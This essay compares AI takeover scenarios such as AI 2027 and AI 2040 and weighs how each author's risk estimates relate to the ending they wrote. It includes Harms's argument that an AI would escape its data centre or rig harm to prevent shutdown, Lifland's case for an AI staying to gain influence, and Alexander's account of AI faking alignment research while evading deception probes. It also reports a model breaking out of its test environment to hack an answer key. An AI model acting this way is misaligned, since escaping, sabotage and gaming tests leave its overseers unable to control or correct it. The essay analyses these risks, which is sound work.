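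The race ending has a second branching point, because an AI could take over without killing everyone. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of extinction below 50% if misaligned AI takes over, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks the AI could keep people alive using very few of its resources, perhaps by moving them somewhere out of the way. It might do so because it cared about them slightly, or as part of an acausal trade with aliens who care about humans. Acausal trade is a speculative kind of cooperation in which parties that can't communicate act on predictions of what the others would do.

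The next table shows four imaginary authors. Only their even or nearly even odds of extinction resemble anything the real team has said.

| Author | Chance of takeover | Chance of extinction if AI takes over | Takeover with extinction | Takeover with survivors | Humans keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
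| D | 70% | 40% | 28% | 42% | 30% |

Authors A, B and C could write the race ending, since each expects a takeover and gives even odds that it would lead to extinction. Their overall estimates of extinction range from 27.5% to 47.5%, so none of them thinks it is more likely than not. Author D, whose view of extinction is closest to Lifland's, should write an ending in which humanity survives if she follows the rule strictly.

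Author C thinks the most likely of the three final outcomes is that humans keep control. But she starts by asking whether AI takes over, and because she puts the chance of that at 55%, her story follows the takeover branch. Choosing the most likely event at each step can therefore produce an ending that the author considers less likely than its main alternative.

The probability is lower still if the events must also happen on the story's schedule. If author B agreed with Alexander that events had only a 20% chance of moving as fast as in AI 2027, she would put the chance of takeover and extinction on that schedule at 0.2 × 0.35, or 7%. The figure would be somewhat higher if faster progress makes a takeover more likely, as Kokotajlo apparently believes. Either figure is far below what a reader might infer from the ending. Harms, for example, who knows the field well, summed up the scenario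 as predicting "a strong chance" that everyone would be effectively dead within six years.

Leaving out rare events also distorts the story because an event that is unlikely in any one month can be likely over several years. Lifland's extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, which gives it an 84% chance (1 − 0.97^60) of happening at least once in 60 months. Over the 32 months between the publication of AI 2027 and the end of 2027, the chance is 62%.

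Harms makes a similar point in his review for MIRI, comparing the method to planning a building project by imagining each step going normally. Wars, tariffs and new laws can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can hasten it, so a scenario without surprises will usually show AI advancing too fast. The November update shows that surprises can also speed AI up.

The effect of the missing surprises on the ending is harder to predict. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did. Such a shock could persuade governments to slow down, while a war over Taiwan could make both sides race harder. AI 2027 includes a leaked memo, but nothing on the scale of Alexander's warning shot.

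### One author's figures and his happier story

Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives the most detailed probabilities anyone on the team has published. He sees a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a terrible regime or a nuclear war. That 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, so it adds 24 percentage points and brings the total chance of a bad outcome to 44%.

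Alexander still gives his p(doom) as 20%, which covers only the first of these dangers. Someone with the same beliefs who counted any permanent loss of human potential as doom would report more than 40%. Alexander admits that his numbers are rough. He thinks his estimate should be a few points higher without an international pause and a few points lower if one is possible, but he rounds both to 20% and concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

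Alexander's most likely story ends well, which is consistent with his 44% estimate for a bad outcome. AGI arrives in 2031, and soon afterwards AI systems as good as top human researchers begin to work on alignment. People develop probes that detect when an AI is being deceptive, but training against the probes sometimes teaches the AI to hide its scheming better. With help from other safety techniques, the probes eventually work, and by the time superintelligence arrives it is trustworthy enough to finish the alignment work. Alexander readily describes a variation in which the probes fail.

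He published these figures after AI 2027, so they can't show what he believed while he was rewriting it. There is good evidence that his timelines didn't change much, because he said in 2025 that they were later than the scenario's. The evidence on risk is weaker. He writes that his p(doom) was 20% before he considered a pause realistic, but doesn't say when that was. If he already held that view in early 2025, he helped to write a vivid account of human extinction while thinking it unlikely. That would be consistent with his role, which was to improve the prose of a forecast that others had made.

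### An objection from a more pessimistic reader

Harms thinks AI 2027 is too hopeful, while many other critics think it is too bleak. He writes that the race ending is "the only realistic path presented" and that the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". He was speaking for himself and not for MIRI, though his view fits the institute's reputation for pessimism.

He also doesn't believe that American or Chinese leaders would take misalignment seriously enough to give up their best AI. They are used to managing human beings, so he expects them to ask for better oversight when they need an AI with a fundamentally different kind of mind. He expects that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the technology to a third. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium would work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

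Harms also expects Agent-4 to behave differently. He argues that it would have read AI 2027 and would know that a committee might vote to shut it down, so it would escape from its data centre in advance or arrange for something bad to happen if anyone switched it off. Some countries might host it in return for help with their economies. If he is right, the slowdown ending fails at the first step because the committee votes too late.

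Lifland wasn't answering Harms, but he gave AXRP a reply by explaining why an AI might stay at its company rather than escape. An AI that escapes gives up most of its computing power, because a few companies own most of the advanced chips, and it risks uniting people against it if someone notices. By staying, it can gain influence over its company and then over the government. Lifland says Kokotajlo has long argued this. He accepts that escape looks more attractive to an AI that can't pass its goals on to its successor.

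His reply works well for the race ending, in which people go on trusting Agent-4, but less well for the slowdown ending, in which they are about to stop. An AI that foresaw that vote would have much less to gain by staying, so Harms has found a weakness in that ending. His objection is weaker if Agent-4 is confident the vote will go its way, or if the company would catch it trying to leave.

The authors would accept part of Harms's criticism. They never offered the slowdown ending as a plan, and Lifland says they would all agree that the people in it couldn't be very confident of success. But Lifland maintains that both endings are plausible. Harms suspects that the slowdown seems even less realistic to him than to the authors, so they disagree about how unlikely it is.

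Even Harms would have written the race ending somewhat differently. In the future he considers most likely, people lose control in 2028, a little later than in the story. He doubts that a superintelligence would need a biological weapon. He expects it to replace people with more efficient tools, then domesticate the survivors, persuade them to kill themselves or use ordinary robots to kill them. He is also more hopeful about the long run than his verdict on the two endings suggests. He considers it unlikely but possible that humanity will reach 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster, and he thinks it will probably be safe if it does.

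Kokotajlo had run many tabletop games based on the same situation as AI 2027, and Harms encouraged him to compile statistics on how they turned out. These would show how often players who started from the team's assumptions reached an ending other than the two the team wrote.

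## Whether an author's stated risk predicts the ending

An author's p(doom) only weakly predicts how their scenario ends. Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander have published almost the same estimates of the danger, but Christiano's best-known scenario ends with people losing control of their future, while the scenario Alexander considers most likely ends well. Authors who are nearly certain of disaster do write scenarios that end in disaster. For other authors, the ending depends more on the question they set out to answer and on narrower beliefs, such as whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

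Scenarios by one or two people are the best place to look for a link between an author's stated risk and the ending, because readers can compare one person's belief with one ending.

### Four ways for humanity to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways, which gives four survival stories.

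| Survival story | Premise that fails | What happens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI becomes extremely powerful | The science proves too hard | Money, talent and AI that improves AI keep pushing abilities up |
| Cultural plateau | AI becomes extremely powerful | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by carrying on, and the ban has to last |
| Alignment | Powerful AI destroys humanity | The AI has no goal that leads it to do so | Competition for resources and control creates conflict even with an indifferent AI |
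| Oversight | Powerful AI destroys humanity | People detect and disable every dangerous system | Small risks of failure add up over a long time |

Alignment has a weaker meaning here than usual. An AI counts as aligned if none of its goals lead it to destroy people, even if it doesn't serve them or share their values. It could leave for space, for example, or keep humanity in a kind of wildlife refuge.

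Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count more than extinction as a failure to survive. They include a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. But they count humanity as having survived if AI holds political power and still leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so not every AI takeover is a failure to survive.

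The four stories work like layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives p(doom). Someone who gives every layer a 10% chance of working gets 66% (0.9 to the fourth power), while someone who gives every layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, Cappelen and colleagues report roughly 24% to 81%, though the lower end should be 32% (0.75 to the fourth power).

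The same method gives the chance of each ending. Cappelen and colleagues invented the first three authors in the next table. The fourth, added here, gives every layer a 40% chance.

| Imaginary author | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 18% | 36% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
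| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 28.5% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 47.9% |
| 40% for every layer | 40% | 24% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 13% |

The cultural plateau fan thinks humanity will probably survive, but she still considers doom the most likely single ending because she divides the remaining probability among four others. With five possible endings, doom can be the most likely at any probability above 20%, and it must be the most likely above 50%. Between those figures, p(doom) alone doesn't determine the ending, even for an author who always writes the most likely one. The median summit attendee's p(doom) of 25% falls in that range.

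The author in the last row gives each layer a 60% chance of failing and has a p(doom) of only 13%. If she writes her story one step at a time and always picks the likelier event, as the AI 2027 team did, every layer will fail and her scenario will end in doom.

### The authors side by side

Few authors publish a probability with their scenario, and the numbers that circulate are not always reliable. In *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, Globaia charts individual estimates but omits any it couldn't trace to the person's own words, so it gives none for several prominent people. In the table below, a blank means that neither the scenario nor the author's commentary on it gives a figure or date, though the author may have given one elsewhere. The numbers for Christiano come from a post and an interview in 2023, four years after his scenario. The row for Alexander covers the short story he calls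 most likely in *My AI Opinions*, not his work on AI 2027.

| Author and date | Stated risk | Timeline | Key date in the story | Ending | Survival story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | 22% for AI takeover; 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of powerful AI | AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy: 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | | People gradually lose control | None: doom by loss of autonomy |
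| Hobbhahn, 2022 | | Explores a median of about 2036 for transformative AI; expected faster progress by April 2023 | 2050 | AI runs the world, for good or ill | Undecided |
| Clymer, 2025 | | | About 2027 | AI takeover | None: doom |
| Laine, 2025 | | | 2040 | AI is under control, but most people are powerless | Alignment, at the border with doom |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | | Slow spread, as with earlier technologies | | AI stays an ordinary technology | Closest to technical plateau |
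| Buterin, 2025 | | Later than 2027 | | None; disputes that doom is assured | Closest to oversight |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No percentage; nearly all paths lead to ruin if anyone builds superintelligence | Uncertain | As early as possible | Extinction | None: doom |
| Alexander, 2026 | 20% that the first AIs humans couldn't stop will want to eliminate humanity; 44% for any permanent loss of potential | AGI: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | AGI in 2031, superintelligence in the late 2030s | AI is trustworthy and helps to finish the alignment work | Alignment |

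Only Christiano and Alexander give probabilities for defined outcomes. Two people are too few for a meaningful correlation, since a straight line always passes through two points. If the true correlation between stated risk and the grimness of the ending were a fairly strong 0.5, a study would need about 29 authors to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The authors would also have to be independent of each other, but Hobbhahn took Kokotajlo's earlier scenario as a model.

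Some of the coding is also disputable. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that science will prevent extremely powerful AI for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues point out that common reasons for expecting a plateau, such as a shortage of training data, may apply to the next few decades rather than to millennia. Slow progress could delay the other three questions without answering them.

Hobbhahn ends his story before showing whether AI turns out well or badly for humanity. By 2050, AGIs outnumber people, and humans have effectively given up control. He writes that this world could easily lead to unprecedented wellbeing or to extinction, depending on an "alignment coinflip". He uses the coinflip as an image of luck, so it would be wrong to record his p(doom) as 50%.

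Clymer's title, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, claims only that a takeover within two years is possible. Daniel Faggella introduces him in The Trajectory's *Joshua Clymer* as a researcher who has spent years working on whether institutions are ready for AGI. Someone with that interest has a reason to write about a fast takeover even if he thinks a slower one, or none, is more likely.

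### A bleak belief and a bleak ending

Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest case of an author's belief matching the ending. In their story, an AI called Sable destroys humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, they explain that they are predicting the ending and that the details are only illustrative. They think nobody can forecast the path of AI in detail, just as nobody can forecast the weather a month from now, but that almost every path ends the same way.

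Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could have begun. Researchers might find a better way to give AI long-term memory. Progress might stall for years until someone discovers a new algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem, until one ordinary day the machines can push humanity aside. Yudkowsky and Soares expect ruin in each case, so changing their minds about the route or the date would not change the ending they write.

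One story can't show that nearly all stories end alike. Its two authors accept this, saying that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing and that their case depends on the arguments elsewhere in the book. But a hundred stories by the same two people would still share their assumptions about how hard alignment is.

Their claim is also conditional, as the book's title shows. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity never builds it. Her p(doom) is 47.5%, even though she agrees with nearly everything in the book. When Christiano published his estimates, one participant in the discussion put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if efforts to govern AI fail, but was reluctant to say how likely they were to fail. Christiano replied that he would give human-built AI about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody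 tried to prevent it, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. The two conditions aren't identical, but he thought the gap between 95% and 50% reflected a real disagreement about how hard the problem is.

### A failure story from someone who expects no takeover

Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* describes people gradually losing their ability to steer the world as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, or seek influence for themselves. He doesn't consider this the most likely future. In 2023 he gave separate estimates for different outcomes.

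| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI built by humans takes over | 15% |
| AI built by humans doesn't take over, but a later AI does | 7% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die from other causes, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way in that period | 15% |

The two kinds of takeover add up to 22%, and in half of those cases most people die. Adding the 9% and the final 15% gives 46% for irreversible damage. His p(doom) could therefore be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether it means most people dying from a takeover, most people dying from any of these causes, any takeover, or any irreversible damage. He warned that such figures changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

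On these numbers, Christiano gives a 78% chance that AI doesn't take over. He wrote an ending in which it does because he was asking how failure would happen if it occurred. A reader who forgets that condition will think he is much more pessimistic than he is.

According to an online comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the wording of an early draft of *What Failure Looks Like* led journalists to think that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely. Readers can't tell from a story about slow failure how likely fast failure is.

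Christiano told a much happier story when Dwarkesh Patel instead asked him what a good world after AGI would look like, in the late 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He imagined people putting their money in an index fund while AI systems ran the companies. Groups of humans would still compete and even fight wars, with AI increasingly acting for them, and in the very long run something like a strong world government would make war rare. He thought this was the most desirable of the feasible worlds because people could take generations to decide whether to hand the future to machines.

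His beliefs may have changed between 2019 and 2023, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But his figures are consistent with both stories, since he gives substantial probability to both the failure and the tolerable future. He described whichever one fit the question he was answering.

Christiano and Alexander wrote opposite endings despite giving similar estimates of risk. Christiano gives 22% for a takeover and 46% for any irreversible damage, and Alexander's nearest equivalents are 20% and 44%. The similarity is partly a coincidence of definitions, because Christiano's 22% includes takeovers by AI that isn't trying to kill anyone. Alexander was describing the future he thought most likely, while Christiano was describing how things would go wrong.

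### Shared dates, different risks

Alexander's timeline and his view of the risk have different sources. In *My AI Opinions*, he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. His median for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, is 2034. Lifland gave 2035 the previous winter, but his definition is harder to meet.

Alexander doesn't defer to the AI 2027 project on alignment. He describes himself as more optimistic than the average person who thinks about AI safety, whereas the AI 2027 team considered takeover the more likely of its two endings. Some of that gap may be because the team was judging a world in which AGI arrives in 2027, while Alexander's estimate covers every possible date.

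The rest comes from Alexander's argument about timing. He puts the chance that the first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity at 20% given the present level of effort, and says it would be 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He argues that the least capable AI that could solve alignment might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since people could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work. If that AI comes before one that could overpower humanity, people can use it to make later systems safe.

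A pessimist can reply that alignment may be harder to automate than most work, and that a misaligned AI could deliberately do the research badly. Alexander answers that such an AI would need good alignment research to make sure its successor shared its goals. It would have to do the work properly while giving people a false version, and he thinks people might catch the deception. He concedes that he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

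This argument depends on the order in which two abilities appear, not on whether AGI arrives in 2031 or 2035. People with the same timelines can disagree about that order.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the race ending of AI 2027 without disputing that AI might be misaligned. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he sets aside both the date and whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He objects that the story gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. By 2029 the same story has cures for cancer and ageing, and Buterin thinks a world with that technology could also protect itself from a plague.

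He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it by a factor of three, and that modest improvements to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. Constant genetic sequencing of the air could also reveal a virus designed to spread without symptoms. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

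He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it, so defenders should eventually have the advantage. A person facing a superhuman persuader could use their own slightly weaker AI to point out the tricks.

Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack their defences, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. By 2030 in the race ending, the AI has won politicians' trust and made a secret deal with its Chinese rival, so the condition about local control has probably failed and the one about information looks doubtful. His reply is therefore more convincing as an argument about what people should build beforehand than as a correction to the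 story's final months. He draws that lesson himself, and warns that helping one well-meaning company or country get far ahead could leave nobody able to resist if its AI were misaligned.

In the scheme of survival stories, Buterin is arguing about the last layer, oversight, which is whether people could stop a dangerous AI. The cultural plateau fan in the earlier table gives that layer a 10% chance of working. If Buterin persuaded her to raise it to 50%, her p(doom) would fall from 48% to 27% even though her view of AI's goals stayed the same, and her most likely ending would become a ban on the research, at 28.5%.

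He also thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty, because people would have longer to build defences. A later arrival date can therefore change how an author's scenario ends as well as when it ends.

### Aligned AI and powerless people

In Laine's scenario, people learn to control the goals of AI in time, but most of them still end up without power. Anthropic has superhuman AI researchers by 2028. In 2033, factories ship about 40 million humanoid robots, and by 2040 robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people. Governments no longer need their citizens as workers or soldiers. Most Americans live fairly comfortably, but North Korea's rulers let much of the population starve. Humans still nominally own companies and run countries, but they no longer understand what their AI systems are doing or have any reason to stop them.

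This ending doesn't count as doom if the term means that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It probably does count under the summit survey's definition, which is permanent human disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues would have to decide whether people who have lost all influence over the world have also lost their autonomy, and the answer might differ between Ohio and North Korea.

The ending depends on a belief about competition. One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful. Another argued that many values are compatible with fast growth. Laine called this a good point but expected more intelligence to intensify competition, leaving less room for anything that doesn't help a country or company grow. The second reader replied that preserving people's original values would cost so little, compared with the wealth of an AI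 economy, that those values would survive even fierce competition.

Laine's world in 2040 looks a lot like the one Christiano described to Patel, where AI runs the companies and fights the wars while humans own the shares. Christiano finds that future acceptable because people could still decide later what to do with it, but in Laine's story they have lost that ability. Two authors could describe worlds that look almost the same and still disagree about whether the ending was good.

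Readers who accepted Laine's dates for the late 2020s also disagreed with what followed. In his scenario, robot factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. One reader checked this and found that a square mile of factories, doubling every year, would cover the planet in about 25 years. The reader thought that rate reasonable for technology slightly better than today's, but expected superintelligence to invent machines that spread more like grass or algae, doubling in a week or less. In a world changing that quickly, governments would have little time for the slow political bargaining that fills Laine's 2030s.

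### Whether writing changes the writer

Beliefs and endings could also be linked because writing a scenario changes what its author believes. Hobbhahn gives the most direct account of this. He had found it hard to picture what a median date for transformative AI would mean in practice, so he took a median of about 2036 and worked forward a few years at a time.

He says the exercise made exponential growth easier to accept. The idea that there might be more human-level AIs than people in 2045 had sounded "absolutely bonkers", but seemed much more realistic once he had written the steps leading up to it. He also realised he had underestimated how messy such a world would be. Even if a company aligned its original model, other people might modify it into millions of versions, some unsafe. He came away with a stronger sense that the time for effective action could be short.

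All these changes would make an author more worried, but Hobbhahn gave no probabilities from before and after, so nobody can tell how large they were. In April 2023 he added a note saying that his dates were too late and that he expected much of what he had described for the 2030s to happen before 2030. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before, so news about AI explains the new dates at least as well as the writing does. Readers also influenced him. He had predicted that AI would fill the world with low-quality code, and when someone argued that it would write tighter code than people do, he called that plausible.

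Lifland brought his AGI forecast forward by several years while he worked on AI 2027, but partly because of new data. Alexander, who rewrote several drafts of AI 2027, later gave a p(doom) of 20%, so writing a vivid scenario doesn't necessarily make someone a pessimist.

A change of mind might also be a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares note on the If Anyone Builds It page that the danger feels more real to some people once they imagine a specific path to ruin. Each added detail should lower the odds of a story coming true, so an author who grows more confident as the details accumulate may be responding to their vividness. But writing can also expose a gap in an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story of their own, and say that hopeful stories tend to make AI unrealistically weak or easy to align. This relies on their own judgment of what is realistic,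 and a sceptic could reply that stories of doom make AI unrealistically powerful or hard to align.

In a fair test, authors would record their probabilities, write a hopeful or a grim scenario assigned at random, and then record their probabilities again. If each group moved towards the ending it had written, imagining that ending would be the likely cause. If both groups moved in the same direction, they might have learned something about the problem.

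### Dates compared with endings

Authors' timelines seem to predict a scenario's dates somewhat better than their p(doom) predicts its ending, though only a few cases support this. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 began close to Kokotajlo's median. Alexander's most likely story has AGI in 2031, three years before his median, as expected when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Hobbhahn based his dates on a median he had chosen to explore, so they were bound to match it.

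Yudkowsky and Soares are the clear exception. They started their story as early as possible because "a story set close to the present is much easier to write". An author who begins in 2040 has to invent 15 years of technology and politics first, and readers may doubt each invention. Any author could choose an early date for the same reason, even one who expects AGI much later. AI 2027 was also set earlier than its lead author's median forecast by the time it appeared. The year in a scenario is therefore best read as towards the early end of what the author expects, although Hobbhahn soon thought his own dates were too late.

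Dates are better evidence of an author's views than endings because an author can choose any date, so a story in which AGI arrives in 2031 can still be informative about a forecast centred on 2034. An author has only a few kinds of ending to choose from, and one who puts the chance of disaster at 22% or 46% has to write either a disaster or something else. Readers can't see the author's doubts from either the date or the ending. Alexander leaves a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045, partly because he respects people like Narayanan and Kapoor who expect slow change, but a story in which it arrives in 2031 doesn't convey that uncertainty.

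## How the purpose of a scenario and the author's employer affect its ending

Authors can write opposite endings for different purposes without changing their view of the risk. The AI Futures Project did this when it wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and later *AI 2040* as a recommendation. The influence of an author's employer is harder to isolate. Heads of AI laboratories write hopeful endings, but a person who thought a good ending required the laboratories to stop would be unlikely to run a laboratory.

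### The same team with a different purpose

The two scenarios are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since they came out 15 months apart and four people worked on both. Other things changed between them, as Larsen led the second project, two new authors joined, and Scott Alexander contributed less. But the team was still pessimistic. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that loss of control is more likely than not if there is a race. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

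AI 2027 and AI 2040 differ mainly in how the team chose events. For AI 2027, the team picked what seemed most plausible at each step. AI 2040 follows the same rule for nearly everyone except the American government. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them.

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans. Kokotajlo described the plans in an August 2026 interview on *Scaling Laws*, Lawfare's podcast on AI and law.

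| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Makes a deal to shut down AI development |

The winner chooses Plan A. In 2029 the two countries agree to track down existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and publish the research done in their training data centres. To discourage cheating, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, the owners would destroy their own chips to stop the other side from taking them, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had at the start.

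After a pause of about six months, AI improves gradually until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. Governments then stop it from improving further while vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment under close guard. In 2040, once people are confident the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

### Which parts are predictions

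Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in AI 2040 is a prediction except the key recommendations, which are listed in a supplement. For example, AI 2040 predicts that under the deal the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs by 2036–37.

Even a recommendation scenario can include things its authors expect but don't want. Here, the authors recommend a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone from the wealth AI creates. In the story, the American government pays foreigners less than its own citizens because the authors think it would, but Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run.

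Readers have found this confusing. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the complaint that the scenario conflates realistic prediction with aspiration. Kokotajlo concedes that the team could have been clearer.

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. These estimates imply a chance of about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) to 17% (0.20 × 0.85) that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Things could also go well without Plan A, but Kokotajlo expects the actual outcome to be worse than Plan A.

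A frightening event can make the good ending more likely. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find an answer key. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%.

### Where the dates and the final scenes came from

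In AI 2040, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The team chose that year partly because it was Larsen's median, although Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner. He told Lawfare that the team also wanted its scenarios to use different years to show that it was uncertain about the timing.

The length of the delay depends mostly on beliefs about treaties and cheating. Alexander points out that arms control agreements often collapse, some within a few years and others after a few decades. The team estimates that China could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A delay of roughly ten years gives researchers time to work on alignment before the risk of the treaty collapsing or a secret project succeeding becomes too great.

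The same beliefs explain why the authors prefer Plan A to a shutdown. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by a reader of the scenario, quotes their view that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. They say they would lean towards a shutdown if they thought the deal would be stable and more capable AI would do little for safety. Someone who shared their fear of AI but trusted treaties more could recommend a different ending.

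Alexander says the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, begins soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow". If the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, he says, people should give them that time.

The intended audience also influenced what the authors wrote. They kept the question of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. Some readers disliked what remained, and Kokotajlo partly regrets including the "crazy transhumanist ending". He told Lawfare that the team writes about a race with China because that is how people in Washington see the problem. Richard Ngo, a critic of the scenario, argues that this framing reinforces a harmful story about a race that nobody would win, and Kokotajlo thinks he may be right.

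Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. He thinks this order is more plausible and a better strategy, partly because a breakthrough could come during the negotiations. The point has become more urgent since the team moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, two years before the governments in the story make their deal.

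### What happened when other people played the same story

The team's tabletop games offer another comparison, because other people make the choices. Kokotajlo says the team has run about 100, and most begin a few months before AI automates AI research. The countries and companies usually race, and people put AI in charge of more and more. By the end, the AIs could easily take over if they were misaligned.

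About ten games began instead with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, so alignment made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

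The games somewhat support the idea that a deal would help. They can't show how likely misalignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned. In the games that began with a race, that decision often determined whether people survived. A count of the endings would therefore partly measure the players' views about alignment.

### Two essays by the head of Anthropic

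Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also written a hopeful account and a worried one. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. That matches the summit attendees' median for extinction or permanent disempowerment, though his phrase could cover other disasters. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published 11 months earlier, describes a future in which AI compresses 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. In that future, medicine defeats most cancers and the human lifespan may double.

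Amodei says in the essay that he usually writes about risks because he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can do more to change the risks. He also worries that an AI company praising AI sounds like propaganda. He wrote this essay about the benefits because he thinks people need an inspiring future to work towards as well as dangers to avoid, so it describes what could happen if things go right.

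He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, so he thinks democracies will have to work to bring about that part of the ending.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He imagines what would worry a national security adviser if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in about 2027. He discusses AI that turns against people, terrorists with biological weapons, governments or companies that seize power, mass unemployment, and the unexpected effects of very fast change. He still considers humanity's odds good if people act decisively and carefully.

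Amodei's two essays are compatible. Someone who sees a 25% chance of disaster can describe a future without disaster in one essay and the disaster in the next. Anyone who read only one would have a poor idea of what he believes.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most clearly about slowing down. In the January essay, he argues that stopping AI or slowing it substantially isn't realistic, because other companies and countries would continue. He prefers to keep advanced chips from autocracies, which could give democracies more time. In AI 2040, by contrast, China's leaders join the deal because they are losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

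### Altman's gentler story

Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) discusses danger much less. Altman writes that the takeoff has already begun. He expects AI that can produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and says robots that can do tasks in the real world may follow in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy become abundant, while people still love their families and swim in lakes. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects society to become rich enough to consider new policies.

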